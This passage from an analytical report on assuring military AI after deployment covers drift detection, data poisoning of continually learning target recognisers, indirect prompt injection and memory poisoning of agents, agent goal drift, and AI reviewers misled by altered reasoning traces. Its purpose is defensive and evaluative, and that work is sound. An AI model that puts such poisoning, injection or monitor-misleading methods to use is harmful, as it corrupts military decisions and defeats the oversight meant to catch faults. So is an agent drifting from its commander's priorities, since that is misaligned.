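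The two requirements conflict, as they do for the vehicle at the minefield. Waiting reduces unnecessary recoveries but also reduces the margin for error. In a dive that loses 200 metres of height per second, the aircraft loses another 20 metres with every tenth of a second of delay. An error in the terrain database reduces the same margin.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it has saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The counts are probably from different dates, and all of them depend on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is easy when the pilot has passed out, as two F-16 pilots had when the system saved them over Nevada in separate incidents in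 2020, according to Popular Science.

AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, and says that such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities. Counts of saves leave out nuisance activations, which matter for judging the system's drawbacks. A dozen saves would be less impressive if the system also spoiled one bombing run in ten, and pilots would probably have started switching it off again.

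Auto GCAS responds in the same way whatever the reason an aircraft is heading for the ground. It would treat an AI agent that had learned a bad habit like an unconscious human, so the design should carry over to learning systems fairly well. However, the monitor also changes. Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 version as "actively being expanded and upgraded". Each update to the terrain data or the recovery manoeuvre therefore needs its own regression tests and entry in the configuration record.

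### When there is nothing to measure

An image recogniser's accuracy cannot be measured directly during operation, as height above the ground can be in flight, because nobody in the field supplies the correct answers. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tried to monitor it indirectly in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*. They work at a US Navy aviation centre and eventually want software that tracks aircraft on carrier decks and keeps learning after it is fielded. Their first experiments used small greyscale images of handwritten digits, rotated by varying angles to represent a changing environment.

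Several small neural networks classified each digit, and the monitor collected trust scores for their answers. One score measured how far an image was from the nearest training image, and another measured the margin between the network's first and second answers. Low scores could trigger a user alert, retraining or a shutdown. Each network had a working set of weights that kept learning and a reserve set that did not. The software could replace the reserve set with a copy of the working set only if the working set met the required standard and the reserve set either failed it or performed worse. Engineers could also require a human to approve the change.

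A network trained on images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees identified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120. A separate monitoring program, trained to reproduce images from a narrow range of angles, made larger errors the further the rotation moved outside that range. The monitor could therefore detect unfamiliar images without using information about which digit they showed.

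Retraining had mixed results. Goodman and colleagues trained the networks on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, then rotated the incoming digits further at each step. On what they call quickly changing data, at 10 degrees a step, retraining made no significant difference. On slowly changing data, the version that replaced its old training images fastest stayed accurate well outside its original range. The monitor raised an alert at 50 to 60 degrees for the versions without retraining or with slow replacement. But the "slow" steps ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, so some were larger than the "quick" ones. The experiments therefore do not establish that speed explains the difference. Each result is an average of only three runs.

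The larger weakness is that the monitor used trust scores as a substitute for accuracy. The two were correlated on these digits, but the Air Force's experimental targeting program stayed confident when it was mostly wrong. An alert from such a monitor is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the system is working well. Confident mistakes can also get into the training data, because the system updated its datasets with its own confident answers. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and a network that confidently labelled it as a 9 would then learn from that mistake.

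Zheng and colleagues go further in their design, though it is a research agenda and has yet to be proven in practice. Along with a label, their recogniser would give the evidence for it, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions under which the answer should be reliable. It would report "unknown" when those conditions fail, and the fallback could then respond to that report. The recogniser would still have to detect that the conditions had failed, which is hard when an enemy has designed the decoy to look ordinary.

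### Targets and enemies

Runtime assurance works best for limits on quantities that a vehicle can measure about itself, such as altitude, position or time since launch. An army could use it to keep an armed drone inside a given area, prevent it from firing after a set time, or keep its weapon locked within 300 metres of a marked hospital. Each of these limits prevents some unlawful attacks if the map is right, and none requires the drone to interpret its surroundings.

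No margin h falls to zero when a supposed truck turns out to be an ambulance, so a monitor cannot use such a margin to check whether an object is a lawful target. Engineers could use a second recogniser as the monitor, but it would make mistakes too. If two recognisers each misidentified one object in 20, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one object in 400. If they had learned from the same images, whatever fooled one would probably fool the other, and the rate could be close to one in 20 again. A person who checks each target can supply knowledge that neither recogniser has and make a judgement about the target that no fallback controller can make.

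The fallback can also be dangerous. Designers usually assume it is the safer choice, but in combat that depends on where the enemy is. A scout vehicle that stops under fire becomes an easy target, even though stopping is safe on a test range. A fighter that pulls up to avoid a ridge may rise into view of an enemy radar, and a drone that flies home when its monitor trips may show the enemy where its operators are. If a ship's air-defence software falls back to doing nothing, it won't stop incoming missiles.

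An enemy can also trigger the fallback on purpose. The vehicle at the minefield gets its position from GPS, the signal that the Russians jammed to defeat the Excalibur shell. An enemy who shifted the reported position by 50 metres could make the vehicle stop in the open or let it drive into the mines. A second source of position, such as counting wheel turns from a known point, would make both attacks harder. If the two sources disagree, though, the monitor cannot determine how far away the line is, and stopping may be as dangerous as driving on. The commander who sets the limits also has to decide beforehand what the vehicle should do in that case.

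## Detecting drift and hostile manipulation

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier evidence less reliable. It often has innocent causes, such as changing seasons, but an enemy can also cause it deliberately. A runtime monitor of position and speed can keep a scout vehicle out of minefields, but it doesn't check whether the vehicle's recogniser identifies objects correctly. Somebody therefore has to look for drift to notice if the recogniser is missing more trucks each week.

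### What can drift

The inputs drift when the camera's pictures change, for example because snow has fallen. Kapusta and colleagues also count sensor degradation as a cause, so a scratched lens can have a similar effect. Software can detect such changes by comparing recent images with a reference set. Goodman and colleagues built a monitor that did this with rotated digits.

The correct answer can change even when the picture stays the same. Suppose the enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary farm lorries. The lorries look the same as last month, so the recogniser still ignores them, but this is now a mistake. Only confirmed outcomes can reveal it, because nothing in the pictures has changed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, calls this kind of change real drift or concept drift, and a change in the inputs virtual drift or data drift.

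The system itself drifts when retraining or accumulated memory makes it respond differently to the same picture. Engineers can detect this by showing it a fixed set of images at intervals and comparing its answers with earlier ones. Goodman and colleagues built a test set into their monitor to catch forgetting.

| What has changed | Example | Signal | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Snow covers the ground | Recent images differ from the reference set | Whether the recogniser copes with snow |
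| Correct answers | Farm lorries carry ammunition | Confirmed outcomes include more errors | Errors that nobody confirms |
| The system | Retraining makes it ignore covered trucks | New answers to a fixed set of images | Anything absent from the fixed set |

Many changes do no harm. A recogniser that relies on heat may work as well in snow as on grass, and an alarm about snow would then waste the crew's time. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) therefore looks for a rise in errors, whatever the cause. One possible cause is a change in how common each type of object is, such as when the enemy puts out more decoys of a familiar kind.

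### Counting errors one at a time

Suppose the recogniser has been wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the army wants to know if that rises to 20 per cent. Staff could collect a fixed number of outcomes and then decide, but a sequential test usually gets there sooner by updating a score after every confirmed outcome. In the classic version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, each outcome changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier it is at 20 per cent than at 10:

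- An error adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.693.
- A correct answer adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118.

The score starts at zero. To allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real rise, staff set the alarm at ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and the all-clear at −2.944. Five errors in a row would trigger the alarm.

If the error rate has risen to 20 per cent, the score climbs by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or 0.044, per outcome. The test ends at the upper limit 95 per cent of the time and at the lower limit 5 per cent of the time, so the average final score is 0.9 × 2.944, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.044 gives an average of about 60 confirmed outcomes to end the test. The true average is slightly higher because the last outcome usually carries the score a little past the limit.

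Crews will not confirm every outcome. If they confirm one engagement in five, detecting the rise takes about 300 engagements. The size of the rise matters even more:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Confirmed outcomes needed, on average | Engagements, if one in five is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 15% | 220 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 60 | 300 |
| 30% | 17 | 85 |

If 40 vehicles run the same version and each has 25 engagements a week, together they reach 300 engagements in about two days. A vehicle that learned separately would need 12 weeks, and its recogniser would have changed again by then.

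If the error rate has not risen, the test ends without an alarm after about 72 outcomes on average and restarts from zero. One test in 20 ends in a false alarm. That is one per 1,440 confirmed outcomes, or about one every seven weeks for the fleet. A rise that begins partway through a test can take longer to detect, up to about 85 outcomes on average, because earlier correct answers may have pushed the score below zero.

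*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly aims for a monitor that controls the probability of a false alarm and shortens the average time to a correct one. Its monitor tracks a model's average risk over the whole monitoring period, which responds slowly to a late rise. After 1,000 outcomes with an error rate of 10 per cent, it takes another 111 at 20 per cent to raise the average to 11 per cent. Restarting the score, as Wald's test does here, avoids that problem.

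The survey of monitoring methods warns that the connection between a model's errors and real drift is "rather vague". If the recogniser started missing farm lorries in the same week that the enemy removed its decoys, the new errors could offset those the decoys had caused and leave the total error rate at 10 per cent. As with regression tests, a separate score for each type of object would reveal both changes, but each score would take longer to gather enough data. With eight equally common types, a rise in errors on only one of them would take about 2,400 engagements to detect.

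### Monitors that need no confirmed outcomes

Crews may be unable to confirm even one engagement in five. *STUDD* (2021) points out that the true answers can arrive too late, only in part or never, and its method detects drift from the inputs alone. Tan, Shih and colleagues, who work with very large datasets at American Express, apply statistical process control in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). Factories use this technique to notice when a machine is going out of adjustment. When computing power was limited, the paper's method detected drift more reliably than earlier ones.

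Such a monitor can raise an alarm on the first snowy morning, before anyone has fired a shot, but it will not raise one about the farm lorries. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that monitors of this kind assume the inputs and the correct answers change together, so they cannot detect when the correct answer to a familiar input changes. According to *Request-and-Reverify* (2018), they also tend to give false alarms because noise is hard to distinguish from a real change. Even a correct alarm may not help engineers much with the repair. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, found that every method could identify when drift occurred, but very few could identify how or where the data had changed.

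*Request-and-Reverify* proposes testing in two stages when true answers are hard to obtain. The scout fleet could do something similar by using the input monitor's alarms to trigger extra confirmation. After an alarm, crews would confirm every engagement instead of one in five, which would cut the wait for a verdict from 300 engagements to 60. They would still have to check a random sample in weeks without an alarm, or the lorries would go unnoticed.

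### Why battlefield feedback is biased

The sequential test assumes that confirmed outcomes are typical of all outcomes, but in war they rarely are. Crews look at what they have hit more often than at what they have driven past. Suppose the fleet encounters 200 trucks and 800 harmless objects in a week, and crews check every alert but nothing else. The engineers then issue a more cautious version:

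| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for real trucks | 160 | 100 |
| False alerts | 40 | 10 |
| Share of alerts found wrong | 20% | 9% |
| Trucks missed | 40 | 100 |
| True error rate, all objects | 8% | 11% |

The crews would report a great improvement, although the recogniser now misses half the trucks. If the engineers then retrained it on the checked alerts, the training data would contain only what it had flagged and none of the 100 trucks it missed, so the next version might miss more.

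To correct this, crews would have to check some of the objects the recogniser passed over. With the old version, crews who checked 40 of these 800 objects would find about two missed trucks in an average week and none in about one week in eight. Each check uses fuel and may expose a vehicle to fire, so commanders will be tempted to stop checking after several weeks without finding a missed truck.

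Slow assessment also delays detection. If it takes ten days to learn what a strike hit, the fleet will need about 12 days to detect a rise it could otherwise detect in two. With weekly updates, the depot will have replaced the faulty version by then, so every outcome must be recorded with the version that produced it. Some assessments will also be wrong, because a burnt wooden frame can look much like a burnt truck from the air.

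Agents that choose their own sources create a related problem. Richard and colleagues note that when such an agent consults different sources under different test conditions, each condition changes both the inputs and the result. Testers then find it harder to tell whether the condition itself caused a difference in performance. In the field, an agent that stops querying a faulty radar also stops collecting evidence that could show the radar has recovered.

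### How an enemy can exploit learning

A decoy fools the recogniser a vehicle carries today, while data poisoning affects later versions by corrupting the data they learn from. An enemy with access to the army's storage or radio links could alter images or labels after the vehicles collected them.

An enemy could also influence the data used to train the recogniser without breaking into any system, by staging scenes that the vehicles' cameras record and crews label in good faith. If the enemy kept sending harmless canvas-covered lorries past the vehicles, crews would repeatedly reject the alerts. A recogniser that learned from those rejections might stop reporting covered lorries altogether.

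A third approach is to tamper with the update on its way from the depot rather than with the data. This path is probably the best guarded, but one altered file could reach all 40 vehicles.

Freezing the recogniser protects it from poisoned field data, at least until the next release. But the Pentagon's autonomy guidebook says that a static system responds predictably to enemy actions, and that trustworthy systems that can learn could have a significant advantage in a fast-changing fight.

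### One bad batch

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues measured how much damage a single poisoned batch can do in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025). They trained image recognisers on a series of batches, each with new categories of object, without keeping the earlier images. One experiment used a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, split into five batches of two categories each. The hypothetical attacker could alter one batch, using only ordinary image distortions such as blur, and had no access to the model or the other batches. For comparison, they also trained a recogniser on all the categories at once, with the same part of the data poisoned.

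These are the accuracies at the end of training, for the more damaging of two attacks on the third batch:

| Training | Poisoned categories | Earlier categories | Later categories | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, clean | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| In sequence, poisoned | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| All at once, clean | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All at once, poisoned | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |

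When the recogniser learned categories in sequence, the poisoned batch harmed categories the attacker had not touched, including ones it learned afterwards. When it learned everything together, the harm stayed within the poisoned categories. A depot that mixes old images with new ones should be closer to the second case, and Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that stored clean images weaken the attack. But mixing would not have protected the poisoned categories, which lost more than 47 points, and an enemy who poisons the images of trucks may not care how well the recogniser identifies everything else.

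The word "devastating" in the title fits some of the results better than others. A second training method, which reached only 18.2 per cent accuracy without any attack, lost 3.4 percentage points to the same poisoning and gained 0.4 under the other attack. The attacker also had to corrupt a large part of the batch to have much effect, which would be easier with a small weekly update than with one large training set.

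Engineers watching accuracy during training would have had little warning. They normally hold back part of each new batch for testing, but here the held-back images came from the same corrupted source. The recogniser did reasonably well on them and much worse on clean images.

One proposed defence is to save the model before training on each batch, test it for signs of poisoning afterwards and restore the saved copy if the test is positive. The detector measures how training changes the network's internal responses from layer to layer, and compares the result with a threshold set on an early batch that is assumed to be clean. In tests where 8 per cent of batches were poisoned, it caught 80 per cent of the attacks that altered a whole batch and 60 per cent of those that altered half the categories. It classified 92.3 and 86.2 per cent of all batches correctly, respectively.

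A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 92 per cent of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. At the reported rates, if eight out of 100 updates were poisoned, the detector would catch about six of the whole-batch attacks and discard about six good updates. Against the subtler attack, it would catch about five and discard about 11 good updates. An army might accept losing good updates if skipping one did little harm, but the discarded updates could include the one that dealt with a new decoy.

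### When poison looks like the weather

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which attacks a defence could withstand. They study learning methods that limit how far each update can move a model from its previous version. The attacker knows the model and the current data and tries to maximise the model's errors, while the defender chooses how strongly to restrain each update. A defence succeeds if the model's excess error shrinks towards zero as more batches of data arrive.

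The answer depends on how often the attacker strikes, how much he can alter each batch, and whether he shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifting, even with limited changes | No general guarantee |
| Frequent, with unlimited changes | No general guarantee |
| Infrequent, even with unlimited changes | The error shrinks, given the right defence |
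| Frequent noise within limits, without a shift | The error shrinks quickly, given the right defence |

The first result matters most for the scout fleet. Frequent poisoning that shifts the data looks statistically the same as a legitimate change, so the restraint needed to keep the poison out also keeps out what the model needs to learn. An enemy who changes his vehicles every week produces many genuine changes that can hide the poisoning.

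Infrequent attacks are easier to find, but the size of an update alone is a poor guide. Suppose a poisoned batch pushes the recogniser far off course in week 10, and a clean batch pulls it back in week 11. Both updates are large, so an alarm based only on size might reject the correction. Hu and Duan's defence combines two successive updates in a way that removes the influence of everything before them, so earlier poison does not affect the test. If the result is too large, the defender leaves the model unchanged for that batch.

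The guarantees concern the long run. "Infrequent" means a fixed number of poisoned batches however long learning continues, and "frequent" means a constant proportion. In a six-month campaign with 26 updates, four poisoned ones could count as either. The negative results show only that in some cases no method of this kind can guarantee success, so a particular defence may still work against a particular enemy. They still give engineers good reason to look for evidence outside the data, such as where each image came from.

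### Defences and what they cost

A provenance record for each image would show which vehicle took it, when and where, and who labelled it. Engineers could then remove everything from a compromised vehicle, or limit how much of the training data comes from one place. For example, four vehicles in one valley might supply a tenth of the fleet's images, and a 5 per cent limit would halve that share. But if their crews were the first to meet a new decoy, the limit would also reduce how much the system learns from them about it. Provenance records don't protect against staged scenes, because the record of where such an image came from would be accurate.

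Digital signatures protect updates from tampering. The depot uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the update file, and each vehicle checks it with a matching public key before installing anything. An enemy who alters the file without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. The army has to guard that key and be able to replace it across the fleet if somebody steals it. An enemy could also send an old update that has a known fault but still carries a valid signature. Vehicles can refuse any version older than their own, but they would then refuse a legitimate rollback too, unless the depot signed the old weights again under a new version number. Like a matching hash, a valid signature does not show that the model was sound when the depot signed it.

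Trusted test images can reveal damage that the new batch conceals, if they come from a separate source. Testers could photograph captured vehicles on their own range and keep the pictures off the training computers. Testing on these pictures should show if a recogniser can no longer identify covered trucks, but it won't help with types of vehicle that nobody has captured. Testers also have to keep the pictures secret, because an enemy who knew what they showed could try to cause failures that the tests would miss.

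Delayed learning means holding new data for a period before training on it. A two-week delay would leave time for the ten-day strike assessments to arrive and for intelligence officers to report a staged scene. But the new decoy would keep working during those two weeks, and the army would miss the 24 to 48 hours that West and colleagues want between observation and update. An army could delay only the riskier changes, such as teaching the recogniser to ignore a type of object, and immediately make changes that cause it to report more. This makes sense if missed trucks are the main danger, but if civilians are nearby, changes that add alerts may be riskier.

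Delay and provenance work well together, because a record of where each image came from is useful only if there is time to check it before training. Signatures add little burden by comparison, and an army should use them whatever other defences it chooses.

### Agents that remember

Hostile data can affect an agent without being used to train it. Richard and colleagues describe research on indirect prompt injection, in which a language model treats instructions hidden in retrieved text as commands. An intercepted message could therefore contain instructions that an agent follows, as well as false information. If the agent stores the result, the effect can outlast the message. Before an agent is fielded, testers can plant harmful entries in its memory to see how they affect its later plans.

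To detect a change in a fielded agent, engineers first need to know how much an unchanged agent varies. Richard and colleagues suggest running it repeatedly on the same task, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Software can then compare the fielded agent's sequence of actions with the range seen in those runs. MI9, a framework they cite, monitors an agent's tool use and measures departures with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from zero for identical patterns to one bit for patterns with nothing in common.

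Suppose an agent normally sends 60 per cent of its queries to radar, 30 per cent to drones and 10 per cent to satellites. This week the shares are 40, 30 and 30. The divergence is about 0.05 bits. If each pattern came from 50 independent queries, chance would produce a difference this large only about three times in 100. An agent's queries are not independent, so the repeated runs would better show what is normal.

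The comparison shows that the agent's behaviour has changed, but not whether its goal has. A storm may have blinded the radar, which would make turning to satellites sensible. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It might do so because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and both would look the same from outside. They found several proposed measures of goal drift, including goal persistence and adaptive recovery, but none is standardised. There is no agreed criterion yet for how far an agent may depart from its original priorities before the change counts as drift.

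Engineers can investigate a suspicious change in an agent's priorities by recording everything the agent receives, then rerunning it in isolation and altering one part of its memory at a time. If removing a particular intelligence report restores the old priorities, the report probably caused the change, and an officer can judge whether the report justified it. If removing a note that the agent wrote itself has the same effect, the agent's own reasoning may have led it to a new goal. Replay covers only what was recorded, and engineers can trace a memory to its source only if the system labelled the memory when storing it. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems rarely label memories this way.

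Using another AI model to review the agent's actions would save staff time, but the agent's written reasoning can mislead the reviewer. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, altering this reasoning while leaving the agent's actions unchanged raised the reviewer's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider such reviewers better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. If an enemy can influence what the agent writes, staff should give more weight to its recorded actions than to its explanations.

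After deleting a false memory, staff also have to correct its effects while the mission continues, because the agent may have copied it into summaries, passed it to other agents or acted on it. Restoring an earlier snapshot of the memory is simpler but loses everything recorded since. If a false report entered the memory at 09:00 and staff found it at 18:00, restoring that morning's 06:00 snapshot would also erase 12 hours of genuine observations. The navy could keep the commander's objective in a separate file that the agent can read but not change, and supply it again at each change of watch. This would protect the wording of the objective, though the agent could still misinterpret it.

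## Measuring whether the system is still useful

A target recogniser can keep the same error rate for a year and still become less useful to its crews. The enemy may have stopped using the vehicles it was trained to find, or its alerts may take so long to check that the crews would do better searching with binoculars.

American testers divide utility into effectiveness and suitability. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a system accomplishes its mission when typical personnel use it in the conditions expected in service. AcqNotes' *Evaluation of Operational Effectiveness and Suitability*, a reference page for people who buy military equipment, includes training, tactics and the threat in the definition, so an unchanged system can become less effective. Suitability concerns whether a unit can operate, sustain and rely on the system.

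A system can be effective but unsuitable. In *Then What?*, Miller (2025), an engineer at MITRE, gives the example of an experimental scope for Marine rifles. It addressed real operational problems but needed batteries, so each rifleman would have had to carry spares to use his rifle. Miller considers that enough to rule the scope out. An update can also make a system less suitable. If a retrained model needs more computing power and cuts a drone's flight time from 30 minutes to 20, the unit may lose more than it gains from better recognition.

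The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the model together with the other components, the people who work with it and the system as a whole. Testers ask whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and notice when it behaves strangely. Testers must also support a new evaluation if an update or drift changes the system's effectiveness or suitability in service. For now the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not mature. It therefore does not cover an agent built on a large language model, such as the one that maintains a task group's shared picture, although a tester could usefully ask the same questions about that agent.

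### An update that finds more and delivers less

Suppose a recogniser examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. An update raises its detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent, but also raises false alarms from 1 to 3 per cent of the 9,900 harmless objects. The crew has time to check 150 alerts and chooses which ones at random.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that raise an alert | 90 | 95 |
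| False alarms | 99 | 297 |
| All alerts | 189 | 392 |
| Share of alerts that are targets | 48% | 24% |
| Targets the crew finds in 150 checks | 71 | 36 |
| Targets with an alert that nobody checks | 19 | 59 |
| Targets with no alert | 10 | 5 |

After the update, the recogniser misses half as many targets as before, but the crew finds about half as many. The update would have met a specification that required only a higher detection rate.

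Overall accuracy would also have been a poor guide. The Pentagon's manual defines it as the percentage of correct predictions over a dataset. Here it falls only from 98.9 to 97.0 per cent, and a recogniser that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent, higher than either version, because 9,900 of the objects are harmless.

Whether the update helps depends on how many alerts the crew can check. With the old version, a crew that checks all 189 alerts finds 90 targets. To find more than that with the new version, it would need to check at least 372 alerts. A headquarters with a dozen analysts might be able to check that many and welcome the update, but a scout crew using the same software would be right to refuse it.

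The result also depends on how rare the targets are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the crew would find about 144 in its 150 checks before the update and 133 after it, a much smaller loss.

It is pessimistic to assume that the crew checks alerts at random. If the recogniser gave real targets the highest confidence scores, a crew that started from the top of the list could find all 95 in its first 150 checks. But sorting alerts by confidence may help very little if the scores are a poor guide, as they were in the Air Force's experimental targeting program. The new model may also work better with a higher alert threshold. Engineers should compare the two versions at settings that produce no more alerts than the crew can handle.

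### Comparing versions in service

Engineers can replay recorded missions through both versions and compare what each would have shown the crew. The roads, weather and enemy are the same in both replays, so they cannot explain any difference in the results. The Pentagon's manual lists a related technique, differential testing, which treats differences between the outputs of similar programs as signs of a fault. Unlike a set of separate images, a mission recording also preserves the timing of events. It might show that most of the 392 alerts came in two short bursts, too fast for any crew to keep up.

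A recorded patrol follows the route that the crew took with the old version of the system. If the new version would have sent the vehicle left in the twelfth minute of an hour-long patrol, the remaining 48 minutes show a journey the vehicle would not have made. The recorded enemy also cannot react to the new version. An agent that chooses its own sources is even harder to replay, because the recording contains no results for queries that the old version never sent. A simulator can supply the missing results, but the comparison then depends on how realistic they are. Testers can show the replayed alerts to real crews and time their responses, but crews at a desk know they are not under fire, which may affect those times.

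Running the new version silently beside the old one exposes it to the current enemy and season without giving the crew extra work. The scout depot planned to begin its limited release this way. For judging utility, the most valuable result may be a count of alerts, which in the example above would have shown that alerts were about to double.

Counting the additional alerts does not show how many are real. Suppose the new version repeats every alert from the old one and adds 203 more, of which five are targets. In a silent trial the crew never sees those 203, so nobody checks them, and the engineers know only that the versions disagree. If the new version went into use, crews would have to check about 40 of the additional alerts, on average, to find one target. A silent trial also does not show how people would respond to the new alerts. If both versions share one processor, the trial may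 slow down the version that the crew is using.

Staggered introduction puts the new version into real use in some units before others. Suppose an army has eight scout companies and updates two of them every fortnight, in an order drawn by lot. In the first fortnight, the two updated companies find an average of 52 targets each, up from 40. The average for the six companies still waiting also rises, from 40 to 49, because the enemy moved more vehicles, so the update probably accounts for about three of the 12 extra targets per updated company.

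That calculation assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The Navy sent its Red Sea fixes to deployed ships first, which made military sense but would have biased such a comparison, since those ships were the ones under attack. Choosing the groups by lot avoids this problem on average. With only eight companies, though, one unusually aggressive commander can affect the result more than the software does. Commanders may also object if the draw leaves a company under pressure with the older version.

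Updating one group can also affect the results of the others. An enemy who encounters the new version in one valley may change his decoys everywhere, so the companies updated last will gain less than the first two did. The update's early results can also look worse while crews are still getting used to it.

### Crew, machine or both

A comparison of two versions does not show whether the crew needs the machine at all. To find out, testers have to measure the crew alone, the machine alone and the two together. The alert example gives these results if a crew without the machine picks 150 of the 10,000 objects at random, and if its checks are always right:

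| Arrangement | Targets found | Harmless objects treated as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Old version alone | 90 | 99 |
| New version alone | 95 | 297 |
| Crew with old version | 71 | 0 |
| Crew with new version | 36 | 0 |

The machine finds the most targets when it works alone, but if it could fire without a check, the old version would attack more harmless objects than real targets. The update increases the number of targets the machine finds alone but reduces the number the team finds. The figure for the crew alone is unfair because it assumes a random search, while experienced scouts look along roads and tree lines. A real trial would probably show a smaller advantage for the machine.

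Such a trial also tests only one way of dividing the work. If the crew checked only the alerts near roads, for example, a trial of the same recogniser might give a very different result. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) expected a team's performance to be sensitive to the details of how and when people and machines interact. They saw no theory at the time that designers could use to plan this interaction, and wanted early experiments with real operators or close substitutes.

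Sparrow and colleagues also warn that mission results alone cannot show why a system falls short. A crew that finds only 36 targets may have a poor recogniser, too many alerts or a screen that hides the important ones, and each problem needs a different repair. They therefore want instruments that record the decisions of both the people and the machine. These instruments cost money and may not fit on a small vehicle.

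Practice can distort the comparison. A crew that searches the same terrain twice will remember where the trucks were, so testers need different missions of similar difficulty and should vary the order in which crews work with and without the recogniser. A crew that has used the recogniser for a year may also have become worse at searching without it, which would make the recogniser look more helpful than it was at the start.

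A trial with one vehicle can miss a weakness that the whole fleet shares. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time. A truck that one scout vehicle misses may get past the next two as well, if they carry the same recogniser and see it in similar conditions.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's call

In March 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a tool that could make such comparisons routine. They called the project MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes a system that would connect to a vendor's AI model, run it through set tasks and measure the results. It would also simulate failing networks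 and attack the model with hostile prompts.

The harness is supposed to let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Michael Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes the announcement's question of whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". This is a more demanding test than whether a model can perform a task, because a team using a very good model can still do no better than people or AI alone.

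The agencies also wanted benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, suppliers had to identify the capabilities that matter for a mission, break them into measurable tasks and set fair baselines using open models. The benchmarks also had to resist gaming, because a vendor who knows the tasks can tune a model to them. But dividing a mission into tasks carries the same risk as in the alert example. A model could improve on "detect vehicles" while the team using it found fewer vehicles, and the benchmark would not show this unless it also scored the mission as a whole.

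Companies had 13 days to respond, until 24 March. Neither agency appears to have announced an award or published any results by early October. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), companies submit a short brief, give a pitch and, if money is available, write a full proposal before they can receive a prototype contract. Six months without news therefore does not mean that the project has failed, but so far the call shows only what the Pentagon wants to measure.

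In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, similarly urges the Pentagon to stop relying on vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations, keep benchmarking systems after buying them, and develop measures for human-AI teams.

### Fewer independent testers

Better tools will not help much if no independent tester has time to use them. Programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition route must deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Under the Pentagon's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), operational testers observe the testing of each increment, even if nobody plans to deploy it, and identify gaps for later tests to fill. They do this as part of the development process, "as resources allow".

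DOT&E, which oversees this work for programmes on its list, has since lost staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the 2025 cuts had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on that year's list. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach users with undocumented operational shortfalls.

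The gap is widest among fast-track programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February DOT&E's oversight list included just 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some traditional steps to field equipment sooner. DOT&E's officers fear that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. These officers have an interest in stressing the value of their own work, and not every programme needs their attention, since the services have their own testers. But the services also want the equipment, and for most of these programmes nobody at DOT&E is checking the services' conclusions.

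### Evidence from Ukraine

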